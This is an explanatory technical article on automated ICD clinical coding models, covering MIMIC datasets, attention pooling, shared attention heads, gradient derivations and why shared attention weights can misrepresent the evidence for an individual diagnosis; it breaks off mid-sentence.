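# Explaining single diagnoses in clinical models whose attention heads serve many diagnosis codes

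## How one model assigns many diagnosis codes to one clinical note

Clinical coding turns a patient's medical record into a list of standard codes, most of them from the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Each code stands for a diagnosis or, in some national versions, a procedure. For example, I10 means essential hypertension (ordinary high blood pressure), and Z87.891 means a personal history of nicotine dependence. Automated clinical coding gives part of this work to a machine learning model, which takes the text of a note and returns a score for every code on its list. Someone checking a score will usually want to know which words in the note led to it. This is difficult to determine because the model produces the scores for all the codes at once, using much of the same internal computation.

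### What the codes are for

In the United States, the codes largely determine how much a hospital earns from a patient's stay. *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows* (Gan, Rybinski and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence. The attending doctor writes a discharge summary when the patient leaves, a clinical coder reviews the record and assigns ICD codes, and the relevant codes place the stay in a Diagnosis Related Group, which has its own payment rate. Elsewhere the codes matter more as statistics. In Scotland, the codes feed a national dataset that supports health planning and epidemiology (Dong, Falis and colleagues, *Automated clinical coding*, 2022).

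The ICD is a hierarchy in which chapters divide into blocks, blocks into three-character categories, and many categories into subcategories that add the body site, severity or cause (Tangudomkit, Chairat and Chaichulee's systematic review, *Artificial intelligence for automated ICD-10 coding*, 2026). ICD-10-CM, the American version of the tenth revision, has around 68,000 diagnosis codes, about five times as many as its predecessor. Many of these codes are similar to adjacent ones, sharing clinical wording and differing in a few attributes, such as the side of the body or whether a condition is acute (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, *From Documents to Spans*, 2026). A passage that supports the right code can therefore come close to supporting an adjacent one.

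Coding by hand is slow and error-prone. According to Dong and colleagues, a Scottish coder gets through about 60 cases a day, or one every seven to eight minutes. *Optimising the paradigms of human AI collaborative clinical coding* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports about 32 to 34 minutes per case in a Chinese hospital. Average accuracy in British studies was about 83%, and individual studies ranged from 50% to 98%.

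### The notes and the hospital data

Most research models use only the discharge summary, which condenses the whole stay, including diagnosis and treatment, into one document. Summaries are often long, even though they are written tersely. Those in the main research dataset average about 1,500 words, and some exceed 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word that a model processes as one unit). Dong and colleagues quote a typical line, "a [xx] y/o M w/ Hep C, HTN, CKD, a/w HTN emergency", which describes a man with hepatitis C, hypertension and chronic kidney disease, admitted with a hypertensive emergency. Summaries also use question marks for doubt and plus signs for positive tests. The text that supports any one code may be very short. In *The Anatomy of Evidence*, Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) analysed records in which professional coders had marked the text that justified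 each code, and the marked passages averaged about two tokens.

Nearly all public research on the task uses two collections of de-identified American hospital records, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care). According to the benchmark paper *Mimic-IV-ICD* (2023), MIMIC-III covers patients admitted to critical care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center from 2001 to 2012, and MIMIC-IV covers stays at an academic hospital in Boston. Researchers treat MIMIC-IV as two datasets because some of its notes are coded under the ninth revision and others under the tenth. The counts below come from *Bridging the Version Gap* (Liu and Nguyen, 2026).

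| | MIMIC-III (ICD-9) | MIMIC-IV (ICD-9) | MIMIC-IV (ICD-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 52,712 | 209,326 | 122,278 |
| Different codes | 8,925 | 11,324 | 26,085 |
| Average codes per note | 15.9 | 13.4 | 16.0 |
| Codes that occur fewer than 10 times | 5,244 | 5,174 | 18,143 |

The last row shows what researchers call the long tail. In the ICD-10 part of MIMIC-IV, 69.6% of the codes occur fewer than ten times, so a model has very little to learn from for each one. Gan and colleagues found that the 50 most common codes in MIMIC-III make up about a third of all code assignments, but no stay had all its codes among those 50. Only a fifth of stays had all their codes among the 800 most common.

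The tail of rare codes also explains why accuracy figures can look contradictory. The usual measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted codes that are right) with recall (the share of true codes that the model found). Micro-F1 pools every pair of note and code, so common codes dominate it. Macro-F1 averages the scores for each code, so a code with three occurrences counts as much as hypertension. Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, calculated that a hypothetical system that was perfect on the 500 most common MIMIC-III codes and ignored the rest would get a micro-F1 of 0.842 and a macro-F1 of 0.052.

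The codes assigned to these notes are also imperfect ground truth. Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding*, note that nobody had checked the MIMIC-III codes a second time, and they estimate that the most frequent ones are under-coded by up to 35%. Zhang and colleagues point out that MIMIC-IV includes only discharge summaries, while the hospital's coders also used other documents. Some of its assigned codes therefore have no support in the text, and any passage highlighted as evidence for them must be wrong.

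### From the note to a list of probabilities

The standard design is a multi-label classifier, which gives a separate yes-or-no score to each of many codes for the same note. Large language models now compete with it. *KREL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses one to extract conditions from the note, retrieve candidates from the full list of over 70,000 codes, and check each candidate against the text and the coding rules. Zhang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter language model to write out its evidence before each code. On expert-annotated intensive-care records, the kind of hospital record the classifiers were developed on, it reached a micro-F1 of 57.2, against 54.8 for PLM-ICD, a strong classifier from 2022. On outpatient notes the gap was far wider, at 67.3 against 21.0.

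A classifier of this type first splits the note into $N$ tokens and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. An encoder then turns each vector into a new one, $h_n$, that also reflects the surrounding text, so "failure" gets different vectors in "heart failure" and "renal failure". Mullenbach and colleagues' model, CAML, does this with a convolution, which combines each word with its neighbours in a ten-word window. Later models mostly use a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Many pretrained transformers accept only 512 tokens at a time, too few for a typical summary, so PLM-ICD encodes the note in segments. All the codes use the output of the same encoder.

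The model now has hundreds or thousands of token vectors and needs something compact to base a decision on. Attention provides it by taking a weighted average. The model holds a learned vector $u$, often called a query, and compares it with each token vector by a dot product, which gives the token a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$\alpha_n = \frac{\exp(u^\top h_n)}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} \exp(u^\top h_m)}, \qquad v = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \alpha_n h_n .$$

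Each attention weight $\alpha_n$ lies between 0 and 1, and the weights sum to 1. The vector $v$ is the summary of the note. If a note had only four tokens, with scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0, the weights would be about 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04, because the exponential turns modest differences in score into large differences in weight. The summary would then consist mostly of the first token's vector.

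For each code $\ell$ the model then computes a raw score, the logit $z_\ell$, and squeezes it into a probability with the sigmoid function $\sigma$:

$$z_\ell = \beta_\ell^\top v + b_\ell, \qquad \hat{y}_\ell = \sigma(z_\ell) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_\ell}} .$$

Each code $\ell$ has its own weights $\beta_\ell$ and offset $b_\ell$. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a logit of 2 gives about 0.88. The probabilities of different codes need not add up to 1, since a patient can have hypertension, diabetes and a broken hip at the same time. A high score for one code does not by itself lower the others. The model predicts a code if its probability passes a threshold, which many studies set at 0.5.

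Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce a loss, a measure of how far the probabilities are from the codes that the hospital assigned. With $y_\ell = 1$ if the note has code $\ell$ and 0 if not, the usual loss is binary cross-entropy summed over the codes:

$$L = -\sum_{\ell} \left[\, y_\ell \log \hat{y}_\ell + (1 - y_\ell) \log (1 - \hat{y}_\ell) \,\right] .$$

An average MIMIC-III note adds about 16 terms to the loss for codes that apply and about 8,900 for codes that don't. All of these terms update the same encoder. No term measures where in the note the evidence lies, so a correct prediction of the heart failure code lowers the loss equally whether the model based it on the name of a drug or on the diagnosis itself.

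### Attention heads inside the encoder and on top of it

An attention head computes one set of attention weights. A transformer-based coding model has heads in two places, and the two kinds do different jobs. They are easy to confuse because both use the softmax formula.

Encoder heads help to build the token vectors. In each of them every token has its own query $q_i$, which the head compares with a vector $k_j$ (a key) for every token in the same stretch of text:

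$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m} \exp(q_i^\top k_m / \sqrt{d})} ,$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The result is a whole table of weights, one row per token, which controls how much each token's new vector takes from the others. A transformer stacks many layers of such heads. They all run before the model computes a score for any code, so for a given note their weights are the same whether one later asks about hypertension or about a hip fracture.

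Pooling heads then average the finished token vectors into the summary $v$, from which the model computes its logits. Each head produces one row of weights over the note. A model can use a single pooling head for every code, as in the walk-through above, or several heads that each produce a summary, with the summaries joined end to end. In label-wise attention, which CAML introduced to this task, every code has its own query $u_\ell$ and so its own weights. Liu and Nguyen give each code several sets of weights. Mullenbach and colleagues also tried a baseline without attention at this stage. For each coordinate, they kept the largest value anywhere in the note, which gives one vector for all codes and no weights to display.

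The models that Beckh and colleagues studied have attention heads both in a transformer encoder, RoBERTa, and in a separate attention layer on top of it. When a coding tool colours the words of a note by "attention", it normally shows the pooling weights, which apply to the encoder's output. The vector at each position in that output already carries information from other words.

### What a coder wants from an explanation

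No published classifier is good enough to work unattended on these records. Gan and colleagues report that none of six well-known models got the complete code list right for more than 1.1% of MIMIC stays. Human coders in one small British study managed 54%, on different records. So for most stays a person has to review the output, with a long note and only a few minutes to check it. The useful explanation for that reviewer is the passage in the note that supports the code. Commercial coding software already links codes to passages for this reason. Auditors and regulators also have an interest in these links, since coding errors cost money and authorities may treat some of them as fraud.

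There is some evidence that coders work better with tools of this kind. Gao and colleagues gave nine coders the same ten records. Three worked by hand, three saw only the model's predicted codes, and three used a full interface with a heatmap of the model's attention, an adjustable threshold and similar past cases. Both groups with a model were roughly 30 to 40% faster than the manual group. The full interface gave better precision and recall than the predicted codes alone but took slightly longer. Because each group had only three people and the full interface combined several features, the results don't show how much the heatmap contributed.

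Attention weights became the usual source of such highlights largely because the model already computes them. Each position in the note has one weight, and the weights are positive and add up to 1, so they translate directly into shades of colour. Label-wise attention also gives each code its own set of weights. Mullenbach and colleagues presented this as a main advantage of CAML and asked a physician to rate the snippets it picked out. Dong and colleagues caution that highlighted text mostly shows association, not cause, and researchers have disagreed more broadly since 2019 about whether attention weights explain anything.

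Much of that dispute depends on the difference between two standards for explanations. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model computed, and plausibility is how well it matches what a human expert would mark as evidence. In *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021) show that a plain-English summary can be plausible but unrelated to the model's calculations, while an accurate account in terms of huge vectors can be faithful but useless to a reader.

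An example from Mullenbach and colleagues' study shows how plausibility differs from faithfulness. For the code "Systolic heart failure, unspecified", CAML's attention highlighted a passage about a leaking mitral valve, which the physician did not rate as informative. A much simpler model highlighted a mention of systolic dysfunction, which the physician rated highly informative. CAML's highlight was not plausible, but it may still have been faithful, because valve disease and heart failure often occur in the same patients and the network could well have relied on the passage about the valve. If it did, highlighting "systolic dysfunction" instead would have satisfied the physician but misrepresented what the model used.

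## What a shared attention head is and why it learns evidence for several diagnoses

The passage about a leaking mitral valve is relevant to two codes, valve disease and heart failure, but CAML computes separate attention weights for each. Other models compute one set of weights and use it for both codes, so training favours words that are relevant to several diagnoses. How strongly it favours them depends on how much of the model the codes share.

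### Degrees of sharing

An attention head counts as shared if the model uses its output to score more than one code. For pooling heads, a formula makes this exact. Suppose a model has $K$ pooling heads, head $k$ produces the summary $v^{(k)}$, and each code $\ell$ has a weight vector $\beta_{\ell k}$ for each head:

$$z_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \beta_{\ell k}^\top v^{(k)} + b_\ell .$$

Head $k$ is shared if $\beta_{\ell k}$ is non-zero for at least two codes. Its attention weights depend on the note and the head's query, but not on the code, so the head highlights the same words for every code that uses it.

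Sharing is greatest when all codes use a single pooled vector, so that they differ only in their final weights $\beta_\ell$ and offsets $b_\ell$. Concatenating several summaries changes little if every code uses all of them. In *Clinical NLP with Attention-Based Deep Learning for Multi-Disease Prediction*, for example, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2025) pass MIMIC-IV notes through several layers of attention and then one multi-label classifier, so every head serves every disease. In *A Label Attention Model for ICD Coding from Clinical Text*, Vu, Nguyen and Nguyen (2020) consider a single text vector suitable for tasks such as sentiment analysis, where each text has one label, but not for ICD coding.

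Some models have more than one pooling head but fewer than one per code. *Automatic ICD Coding via Interactive Shared Representation Networks with Self-distillation Mechanism* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2021) uses 64 queries for 8,921 codes. Each query produces a summary of the note, and each code uses the summary that has the highest dot product with the code's own vector, so two codes may use the same head in one note and different heads in the next. *A Pseudo Label-wise Attention Network for Automatic ICD Coding* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) computes 256 attention patterns for 8,907 codes and gives each code its own mixture of them. *Ontological attention ensembles for capturing semantic concepts in ICD code prediction* (Falis, Pajak and colleagues, 2019) fixes the groups in advance, so that codes on the same branch of the ICD hierarchy share heads.

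One reason for these designs is to reduce computation. Wu and colleagues give an example with 10,000 codes, a note of 2,500 words and vectors of 128 numbers. Computing separate attention for every code takes 3.2 billion multiplications, and using 128 shared patterns instead reduces that to about 205 million.

Attention is shared least when each code has its own attention weights. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) describes three models that compute a weight for every pair of token and code: CAML, LAAT (from Vu and colleagues) and PLM-ICD. Each model uses one encoder for all codes, though its pooling heads are not shared. If the encoder is a transformer, all its attention heads are shared too, because their output feeds into every code's score.

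The codes may also share projections, the matrices that transform vectors before the model compares them. *CoLa-ICD* (2026) gives each code several queries, one for each medical term associated with it, but multiplies all of them by the same matrix. JointLAAT, a variant of LAAT, first predicts the three-character categories and then attaches one vector from that step to each code's separate vector.

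### How the training signal adds up over codes

The gradient measures how the loss changes as each number in the model changes, and for an attention score it has a simple form. Take one note and one pooling head that serves all codes, and write $s_n = u^\top h_n$ for the score of token $n$ before the softmax. The derivation needs three pieces:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_\ell} = \hat{y}_\ell - y_\ell , \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \sum_\ell (\hat{y}_\ell - y_\ell)\, \beta_\ell , \qquad \frac{\partial v}{\partial s_n} = \alpha_n (h_n - v) .$$

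The expression on the left is the slope of binary cross-entropy, which is just the predicted probability minus the true answer. The middle one follows because each logit is $\beta_\ell^\top v + b_\ell$. The one on the right comes from the softmax. Raising one token's score raises its weight and lowers all the others, so the summary $v$ moves towards $h_n$ and away from the current average. Multiplying the pieces together gives

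$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_n} = \alpha_n \sum_\ell (\hat{y}_\ell - y_\ell)\, \beta_\ell^\top (h_n - v) .$$

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive the general version of this result for a head that learns to pick one correct answer. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) derives the same form differently. In a coding model, only the error signal changes, becoming a sum over all the codes.

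Training subtracts the gradient, so a token's score rises when the expression is negative. The error $\hat{y}_\ell - y_\ell$ is negative for a code that applies to the patient but has too low a probability, positive for a code that does not apply, and close to zero for codes the model already gets right. The term $\beta_\ell^\top(h_n - v)$ measures how much more the token supports the code than the current summary does. Each under-predicted code that the token supports more than the summary does therefore raises the head's score for that token, and these increases add up across codes. Over-predicted codes that the token supports more than the summary does lower the score.

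The factor $\alpha_n$ scales the whole signal by the attention the token already gets. A token with a weight of 0.001 receives almost no signal, so the weights of words that get little attention early in training are slow to grow. Agarwal and colleagues report that attention patterns often settle early, while the contents of the vectors keep changing.

A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. The patient has heart failure and kidney disease but not cirrhosis, and the model currently gives these codes probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. The note has four tokens, each with a weight of 0.25. Furosemide treats fluid retention, which all three conditions can cause, and creatinine is a blood marker of kidney function. The middle columns give each token's support for each code, $\beta_\ell^\top h_n$, and the last two give the resulting push on its attention score, where plus means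 an increase.

| Token | Heart failure | Kidney disease | Cirrhosis | Push in a shared head | Push in a head for heart failure only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| furosemide | 2 | 2 | 1 | +0.21 | +0.11 |
| cardiomyopathy | 3 | 0 | 0 | +0.08 | +0.26 |
| creatinine | 0 | 3 | 0 | +0.08 | −0.19 |
| daily | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.37 | −0.19 |

The average support for heart failure is 1.25, so the support from "furosemide" is 0.75 above average, and the same holds for kidney disease. Its support for cirrhosis is also 0.75 above average, but the error for cirrhosis has the opposite sign. The push is therefore 0.25 × (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.75 − 0.1 × 0.75), or about 0.21. This is more than twice the push that "cardiomyopathy" gets in the shared head, although "cardiomyopathy" is the better evidence for heart failure and gets the larger push in a head that serves heart failure alone.

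The preference for "furosemide" extends beyond the first training step. Attention weights add up to 1, so more weight on "cardiomyopathy" leaves less for "creatinine". An even split between these two words would add 1.5 to each of the two correct logits, while full weight on "furosemide" would add 2 to both. A shared head can therefore lower the loss more by attending to a word that is moderately good evidence for two diagnoses than by splitting its weight between words that are each strong evidence for one.

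Two codes can also share a head without appearing in the same patient. Training adjusts the query $u$, which the model uses for every note. One patient may have only a broken hip and another only pneumonia. Training on the first note moves the query towards the vectors of fracture words, and training on the second moves it towards the vectors of lung words. One query may be able to serve both, since the softmax compares only tokens within the same note. A query that scores disease names highly in general would give high weight to the fracture in one note and the pneumonia in the other.

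If each code has its own query, the gradient on the attention score of token $n$ for code $\ell$ depends only on the error on code $\ell$, not on a sum over codes. But the encoder and every attention head inside it still receive an error signal that adds up the contributions of all the codes.

Training pushes a shared head towards learning evidence for several diagnoses, but a model with many shared heads could in principle end up with some that specialise in cardiac evidence and others in renal evidence.

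### Too few heads to go round

The number of heads partly determines whether such a division of labour appears. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a setting small enough to inspect completely. The model received 40 examples, each with six input features, and had to predict two outputs for a new case. One output depended on features 1 to 4 and the other on features 3 to 6, so both used features 3 and 4.

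With a single head, the model gave the highest weight to features 3 and 4, which were useful for both tasks. With four heads, it split the heads into two groups, each using only the features of its own task. With three heads, the outcome varied from run to run. In one case, the same head contributed positively to one task and negatively to the other. The data are artificial, and the weights apply to numerical features instead of words, but the single-head result closely resembles the preference for "furosemide" in the example above.

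Heads in full-sized language models also do several jobs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on "successor heads", which help a model continue from "Monday" to "Tuesday" or from 1 to 2. The same heads also take part in copying text, forming acronyms and comparing numbers. The paper describes such cases as superposition, in which a network performs more functions than it has separate components for. Conversely, about a quarter of the attention functions that the paper's method isolated were spread over several heads.

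The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that switching off a head with several functions disrupts all of them, so the experiment shows that the head matters but not what it does. These results come from general language models, and they make it plausible that the encoder heads of a transformer-based coding model also mix functions. They don't show which diagnoses would share a head.

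### Codes that occur together and codes that hardly occur

Co-occurrence adds to the mixing by changing the token vectors themselves. Through the weighted average, training moves the vector of token $n$ by

$$\Delta h_n = -\eta\, \alpha_n \sum_\ell (\hat{y}_\ell - y_\ell)\, \beta_\ell ,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. (The model does not store $h_n$ as a free parameter, so in practice the encoder changes in a way that tends to produce this shift.) In the example, the vector for "cardiomyopathy" moves towards the weights of the heart failure code and also towards those of the kidney disease code, since the model under-predicts both. The word itself does not mention the kidneys. A note from a patient with heart failure and healthy kidneys pushes the other way if the model over-predicts kidney disease there. The association persists to the extent that the two diagnoses really do occur together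 in the training data.

Agarwal and colleagues describe a feedback loop between this shift and the attention scores. A token that helps reduce the error gains attention, which leads to a larger update to its vector and makes the token even more helpful. For a shared head, the error is the total over all codes, so a word can become a strong signal for a cluster of diagnoses that tend to appear in the same patients.

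This can improve accuracy, and Zhou and colleagues use it deliberately. Their example is nerve damage caused by diabetes, which is rarer than other complications of the disease. Signs of diabetes, blocked vessels and kidney damage make nerve damage more likely, so a model that detects them should raise its estimate for nerve damage too. Their system passes the 64 shared summaries through further attention layers that mix them before scoring. The summary selected for a code therefore also contains information that other heads collected.

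Rare codes are another reason to share queries. Zhou and colleagues argue that a separate query for a code with so few notes cannot learn which text to attend to. A shared query can learn from the common codes. When they varied the number of shared queries, macro-F1 was 0.081 with one query, 0.104 with 32, 0.119 with 64 and 0.124 with 128. It fell slightly to 0.116 with 1,159 queries, one for each three-character category. That last setting also started training from different initial values, so the number of queries may not fully explain the decline.

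Wu and colleagues found a similar result. When they replaced separate attention for every code with 256 shared patterns and left the rest of their model unchanged, micro-F1 on MIMIC-III improved by 7.8%. Using too few patterns hurt performance. On a smaller set of Chinese hospital records with 1,177 codes, micro-F1 was 0.767 with eight patterns and 0.806 with 48, and adding more eventually stopped helping. Their model's advantage over earlier systems was largest for codes with fewer than ten training notes. Part of that advantage may come from another component, which represents each code by the text of its official description.

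Rare codes depend heavily on which other codes share their head, probably because they contribute so little to the gradient. A code with three training notes affects the shared query through only those three, while hypertension affects it through thousands. The common codes therefore largely determine what the head attends to, and a rare code does well if its evidence resembles theirs.

### One vector between several diagnoses

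Rare codes with unusual evidence fare worse. In *This Patient Looks Like That Patient*, van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues (2022) observe that a single joint vector for a note tends to fall between several diagnoses, which blurs the features that matter for one diagnosis, especially a rare one. This observation explains a design choice in their model, ProtoPatient, which predicts 1,266 broad diagnosis categories from the information available at hospital admission. The model learns a typical vector, or prototype, for each diagnosis and gives the diagnosis a higher score the closer the patient's vector is to that prototype.

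Averaging is a serious handicap in such a model, because patients in this dataset have a mean of 11 diagnoses and one point cannot be close to 11 prototypes that lie far apart. The ordinary classifiers described so far are less affected because they use dot products instead of distances, and one vector can have a high dot product with several codes' weights at once. But averaging still dilutes the evidence for each code. If 16 codes each depend on a different word and the head divides its attention evenly among those words, each word gets a weight of about 0.06. A word that would add 4 to its code's logit with full attention then adds only 0.25.

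The measurements in the same paper fit this difference. They use the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a patient with a diagnosis scores higher than a patient without it, averaged over the diagnoses. A prototype model with one vector per patient reached 81.9%. ProtoPatient, which has separate attention weights for each diagnosis, reached 83.6% with token vectors of the standard length and 86.9% with shorter ones. In PubMedBERT, a transformer with an ordinary classifier, separate attention raised the result only from 83.5% to 84.1% with standard vectors and from 83.6% to 84.7% with shorter ones. By this measure, the blurring is real but modest in the type of model that most coding systems use. van Aken and colleagues cut every note off at 512 tokens, and a full discharge summary would spread the same attention over more words.

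### Heads shared along the ICD hierarchy

Falis and colleagues examined what shared heads learn when related codes use them. Their 2019 model, which has a convolutional encoder like CAML and predates the use of pretrained transformers such as PLM-ICD, is now mainly of historical interest. It is useful here because the ICD hierarchy determines in advance which codes share which heads, so one can compare what each head attends to with what its codes have in common.

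Each code in the model has its own attention head and also uses the heads of its parent and grandparent in the hierarchy. For instance, code 425.11, hypertrophic obstructive cardiomyopathy, shares one head with the other codes under 425 (cardiomyopathy) and another with all codes in the group 420–429 (other forms of heart disease). The model concatenates the summaries from the three heads and computes the code's probability from the result. It also predicts the parent and grandparent categories as additional training tasks, with much lower weight in the loss.

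The 8,929 codes have 1,167 parents and 179 grandparents, which makes 10,275 attention vectors. Giving each code two private heads would take 17,858 vectors. The researchers compared these two arrangements and two others on MIMIC-III, averaging results over five training runs.

| Arrangement | Attention vectors | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads for code, parent and grandparent | 10,275 | 0.245 |
| Two private heads per code | 17,858 | 0.242 |
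| One private head per code | 8,929 | 0.234 |
| Three levels, but with random parents and grandparents | 10,275 | 0.231 |

The gap between the shared design and two private heads is too small to support a strong conclusion, though the shared design uses far fewer parameters. The random hierarchy result is more informative because that model has the same number of heads and as much sharing, but makes unrelated codes share heads. It did slightly worse than a single private head per code, so the benefit seems to come from pooling codes with similar evidence rather than from sharing itself.

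These scores are not comparable with those of Zhou and colleagues, even though both papers use MIMIC-III. CAML has a macro-F1 of 0.206 in one paper and 0.088 in the other, and much of the difference is probably because the papers average over different codes. *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (2026) reports both averages for the same PLM-ICD model, 7.0% over all codes and 20.7% over only those that occur in the evaluation data.

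Falis and colleagues plotted the queries of 182 common codes in two dimensions to see how shared heads changed the private ones. When each code had only a private head, the queries clustered by parent category, so the heads of related codes had learned to attend to similar evidence. Most of these clusters disappeared when the model also had shared heads for parent and grandparent categories. They infer that the shared heads captured the evidence common to related codes, leaving the private heads to capture what distinguishes one code from another.

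The words that the heads attended to support this reading. The researchers counted a word as a keyword if its attention weight was more than 17 times what it would be if attention were spread evenly over the note, and tallied the keywords for each head. One example is code 198.3, cancer that has spread to the brain or spinal cord. The grandparent head, which serves many cancer codes, most often picked out "cancer", "ca" and "tumor". The parent head, for cancers that have spread to certain other sites, picked out "metastatic", "metastases" and "metastasis". Only the private head picked out "brain", "craniotomy" (an operation to open the skull) and "frontal". For the neighbouring code 198.5, which covers the bones, the private head's keywords were "bone", "spine" and "back".

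The gradient explains this division. During training, notes about cancer in the brain and notes about cancer in the bones both increase the parent head's attention to "metastatic", but only the brain notes increase its attention to "brain". Each shared head therefore learns the evidence that its codes have in common. "Metastatic" is equally good evidence for 198.3 and 198.5, and the word that distinguishes them appears only in the private head's highlights. The keyword counts show only where the heads attended, since the researchers did not remove words to measure how much each one changed the prediction.

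The pattern did not hold for essential hypertension (401), one of the most common diagnoses in the data. The grandparent head for hypertensive disease (401–405) attended mostly to "hypertension", as expected, but the parent head for 401 attended neither to that word nor to anything else useful. The private heads below it attended to "hypertension" again, along with words of their own, such as "urgency", "emergency" and "hemorrhage" for the malignant form. Falis and colleagues suggest that 401 may have had little to add, since neighbouring codes such as hypertensive heart disease are more specific. That would fit the error term in the gradient, which shrinks once another head has supplied the evidence, but it does not explain why the private heads learned the same word again.

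## Whether sharing makes the explanation of a single diagnosis wrong

A shared highlight can be correct for several codes, as "metastatic" is for cancer in the brain and in the bones. The case against sharing therefore needs a longer argument:

1. The explanation on the screen consists of the head's attention weights.
2. Those weights are the same for every code that uses the head.
3. A word that gets attention because it matters for one code need not influence another.
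4. The display therefore misstates why the model predicted a given code.

The first two statements are true of some systems and false of others. Simple arithmetic can test the third.

### What a real display contains

*Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers have widely adopted attention weights as a proxy for a model's reasons. It defines attribution more strictly, as numbers that measure how much each input contributed to one chosen output. It also distinguishes methods whose attribution maps differ between outputs from methods whose maps look much the same for every output. For example, in a photograph of a cat and a dog, a good explanation for "cat" highlights only the cat.

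In *Domain-Specific Pretraining of NorDeClin-Bidirectional Encoder Representations From Transformers*, Ngo, Tejedor Hernández and colleagues (2025) trained two models for a Norwegian coding system to assign the roughly 500 codes in the ICD-10 chapter on digestive diseases. They considered explaining the models' output with LIME and SHAP, which estimate a word's influence by altering the input. They chose attention instead because the model computes it anyway, it takes little extra computation, and it offers "a direct window into the model's decision-making process". They then had ChatGPT write an artificial clinical note, ran it through both models and coloured each token by its attention. "Diarrhoea", "bleeding", "Crohn's disease" and "inflammatory bowel disease" stood out.

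The map's colours combine the attention weights of all layers and heads. These are encoder heads, 144 in the smaller model and 384 in the larger one, so the map would be identical for Crohn's disease, ulcerative colitis and intestinal bleeding. The captions don't specify a code. Every highlighted term makes medical sense, so the map is plausible, but it doesn't show whether "bleeding" raised the score for Crohn's disease, raised the score for something else, or had very little effect.

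Combining all the heads also causes a problem that would exist even in a model with one output. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Michel and colleagues removed each of the 144 heads of the transformer BERT in a 2019 study and found that most contributed little to performance. The heads with the highest average attention were not necessarily the important ones. Heads that hardly affect the result can therefore dominate a combined map.

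Ngo and colleagues also found that the larger model focused its attention more tightly on diagnostic phrases, and linked this to its better accuracy (an F1 of 0.54 against 0.52). That comparison rests on one artificial note, and tightly focused attention does not guarantee that the highlighted words matter.

The second statement does not fully hold for other designs. The maps can differ between codes under label-wise attention and in the models of Zhou and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, where each code selects or mixes shared heads. The statement is strictly true of a single pooling head, and of any display that merges several heads without accounting for how much each code uses them.

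### A worked example

Suppose a model has one pooling head for all codes, and a note contains three informative tokens. All the numbers below are invented. Substituting the formula for the summary vector $v$ into the formula for the logit splits the logit into one term per token:

$$z_\ell = \beta_\ell^\top \sum_n \alpha_n h_n + b_\ell = \sum_n \alpha_n\, (\beta_\ell^\top h_n) + b_\ell .$$

The attention weight $\alpha_n$ is the same for every code, but the product $\beta_\ell^\top h_n$ varies by code because it measures how strongly the token's vector supports code $\ell$. The token's contribution to code $\ell$ is $\alpha_n$ multiplied by $\beta_\ell^\top h_n$.

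| Token | Attention weight | Support for diabetes | Contribution to diabetes | Support for heart failure | Contribution to heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| insulin | 0.40 | 3.0 | +1.20 | −0.5 | −0.20 |
| furosemide | 0.35 | −0.5 | −0.175 | 3.0 | +1.05 |
| creatinine | 0.25 | 1.0 | +0.25 | 0.5 | +0.125 |
| Total | 1.00 | | +1.275 | | +0.975 |

A heatmap of the weights would colour "insulin" most strongly and "furosemide" almost as strongly, whichever code the user asked about. This is misleading for diabetes, because "furosemide" lowers the score. It is worse for heart failure, because "insulin", the most prominent word, lowers the score, and "furosemide" alone contributes more than the total.

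The third statement is therefore correct, and a word can even push the prediction up for one code and down for another. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) requires a faithful explanation to reflect how important each input is and to identify whether it pushes the prediction up or down. Attention weights are never negative, so on their own they cannot identify that direction.

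Sharing makes the raw weights a poor explanation of a single diagnosis, but it doesn't prevent a better one. The table also shows that each diagnosis has its own contributions, even though the weights are shared. The model already has every number needed to calculate them, so a coding tool could colour the note by the contributions to whichever diagnosis the user asks about, such as diabetes or heart failure.

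A mathematical analysis supports using this product. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) studied a classifier with one layer of attention. They derived formulas for its gradient-based explanations and for those from LIME, which deletes words at random and fits a simple linear model to the results. The formulas differ, but both have a leading term proportional to the token's attention weight times its effect through the final layer. If that effect is zero, so is the leading term, however much attention the token gets. The analysis treats a yes-or-no task, but Lopardo and colleagues state that it applies equally to one chosen class of a multi-label model. It does not automatically extend to deep transformers, where approximation errors can build up from layer to layer.

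Contributions need careful reading too, because they don't predict what would happen if the word were absent. Deleting a token redistributes its attention among the others. If the remaining vectors stay the same, the logit changes by

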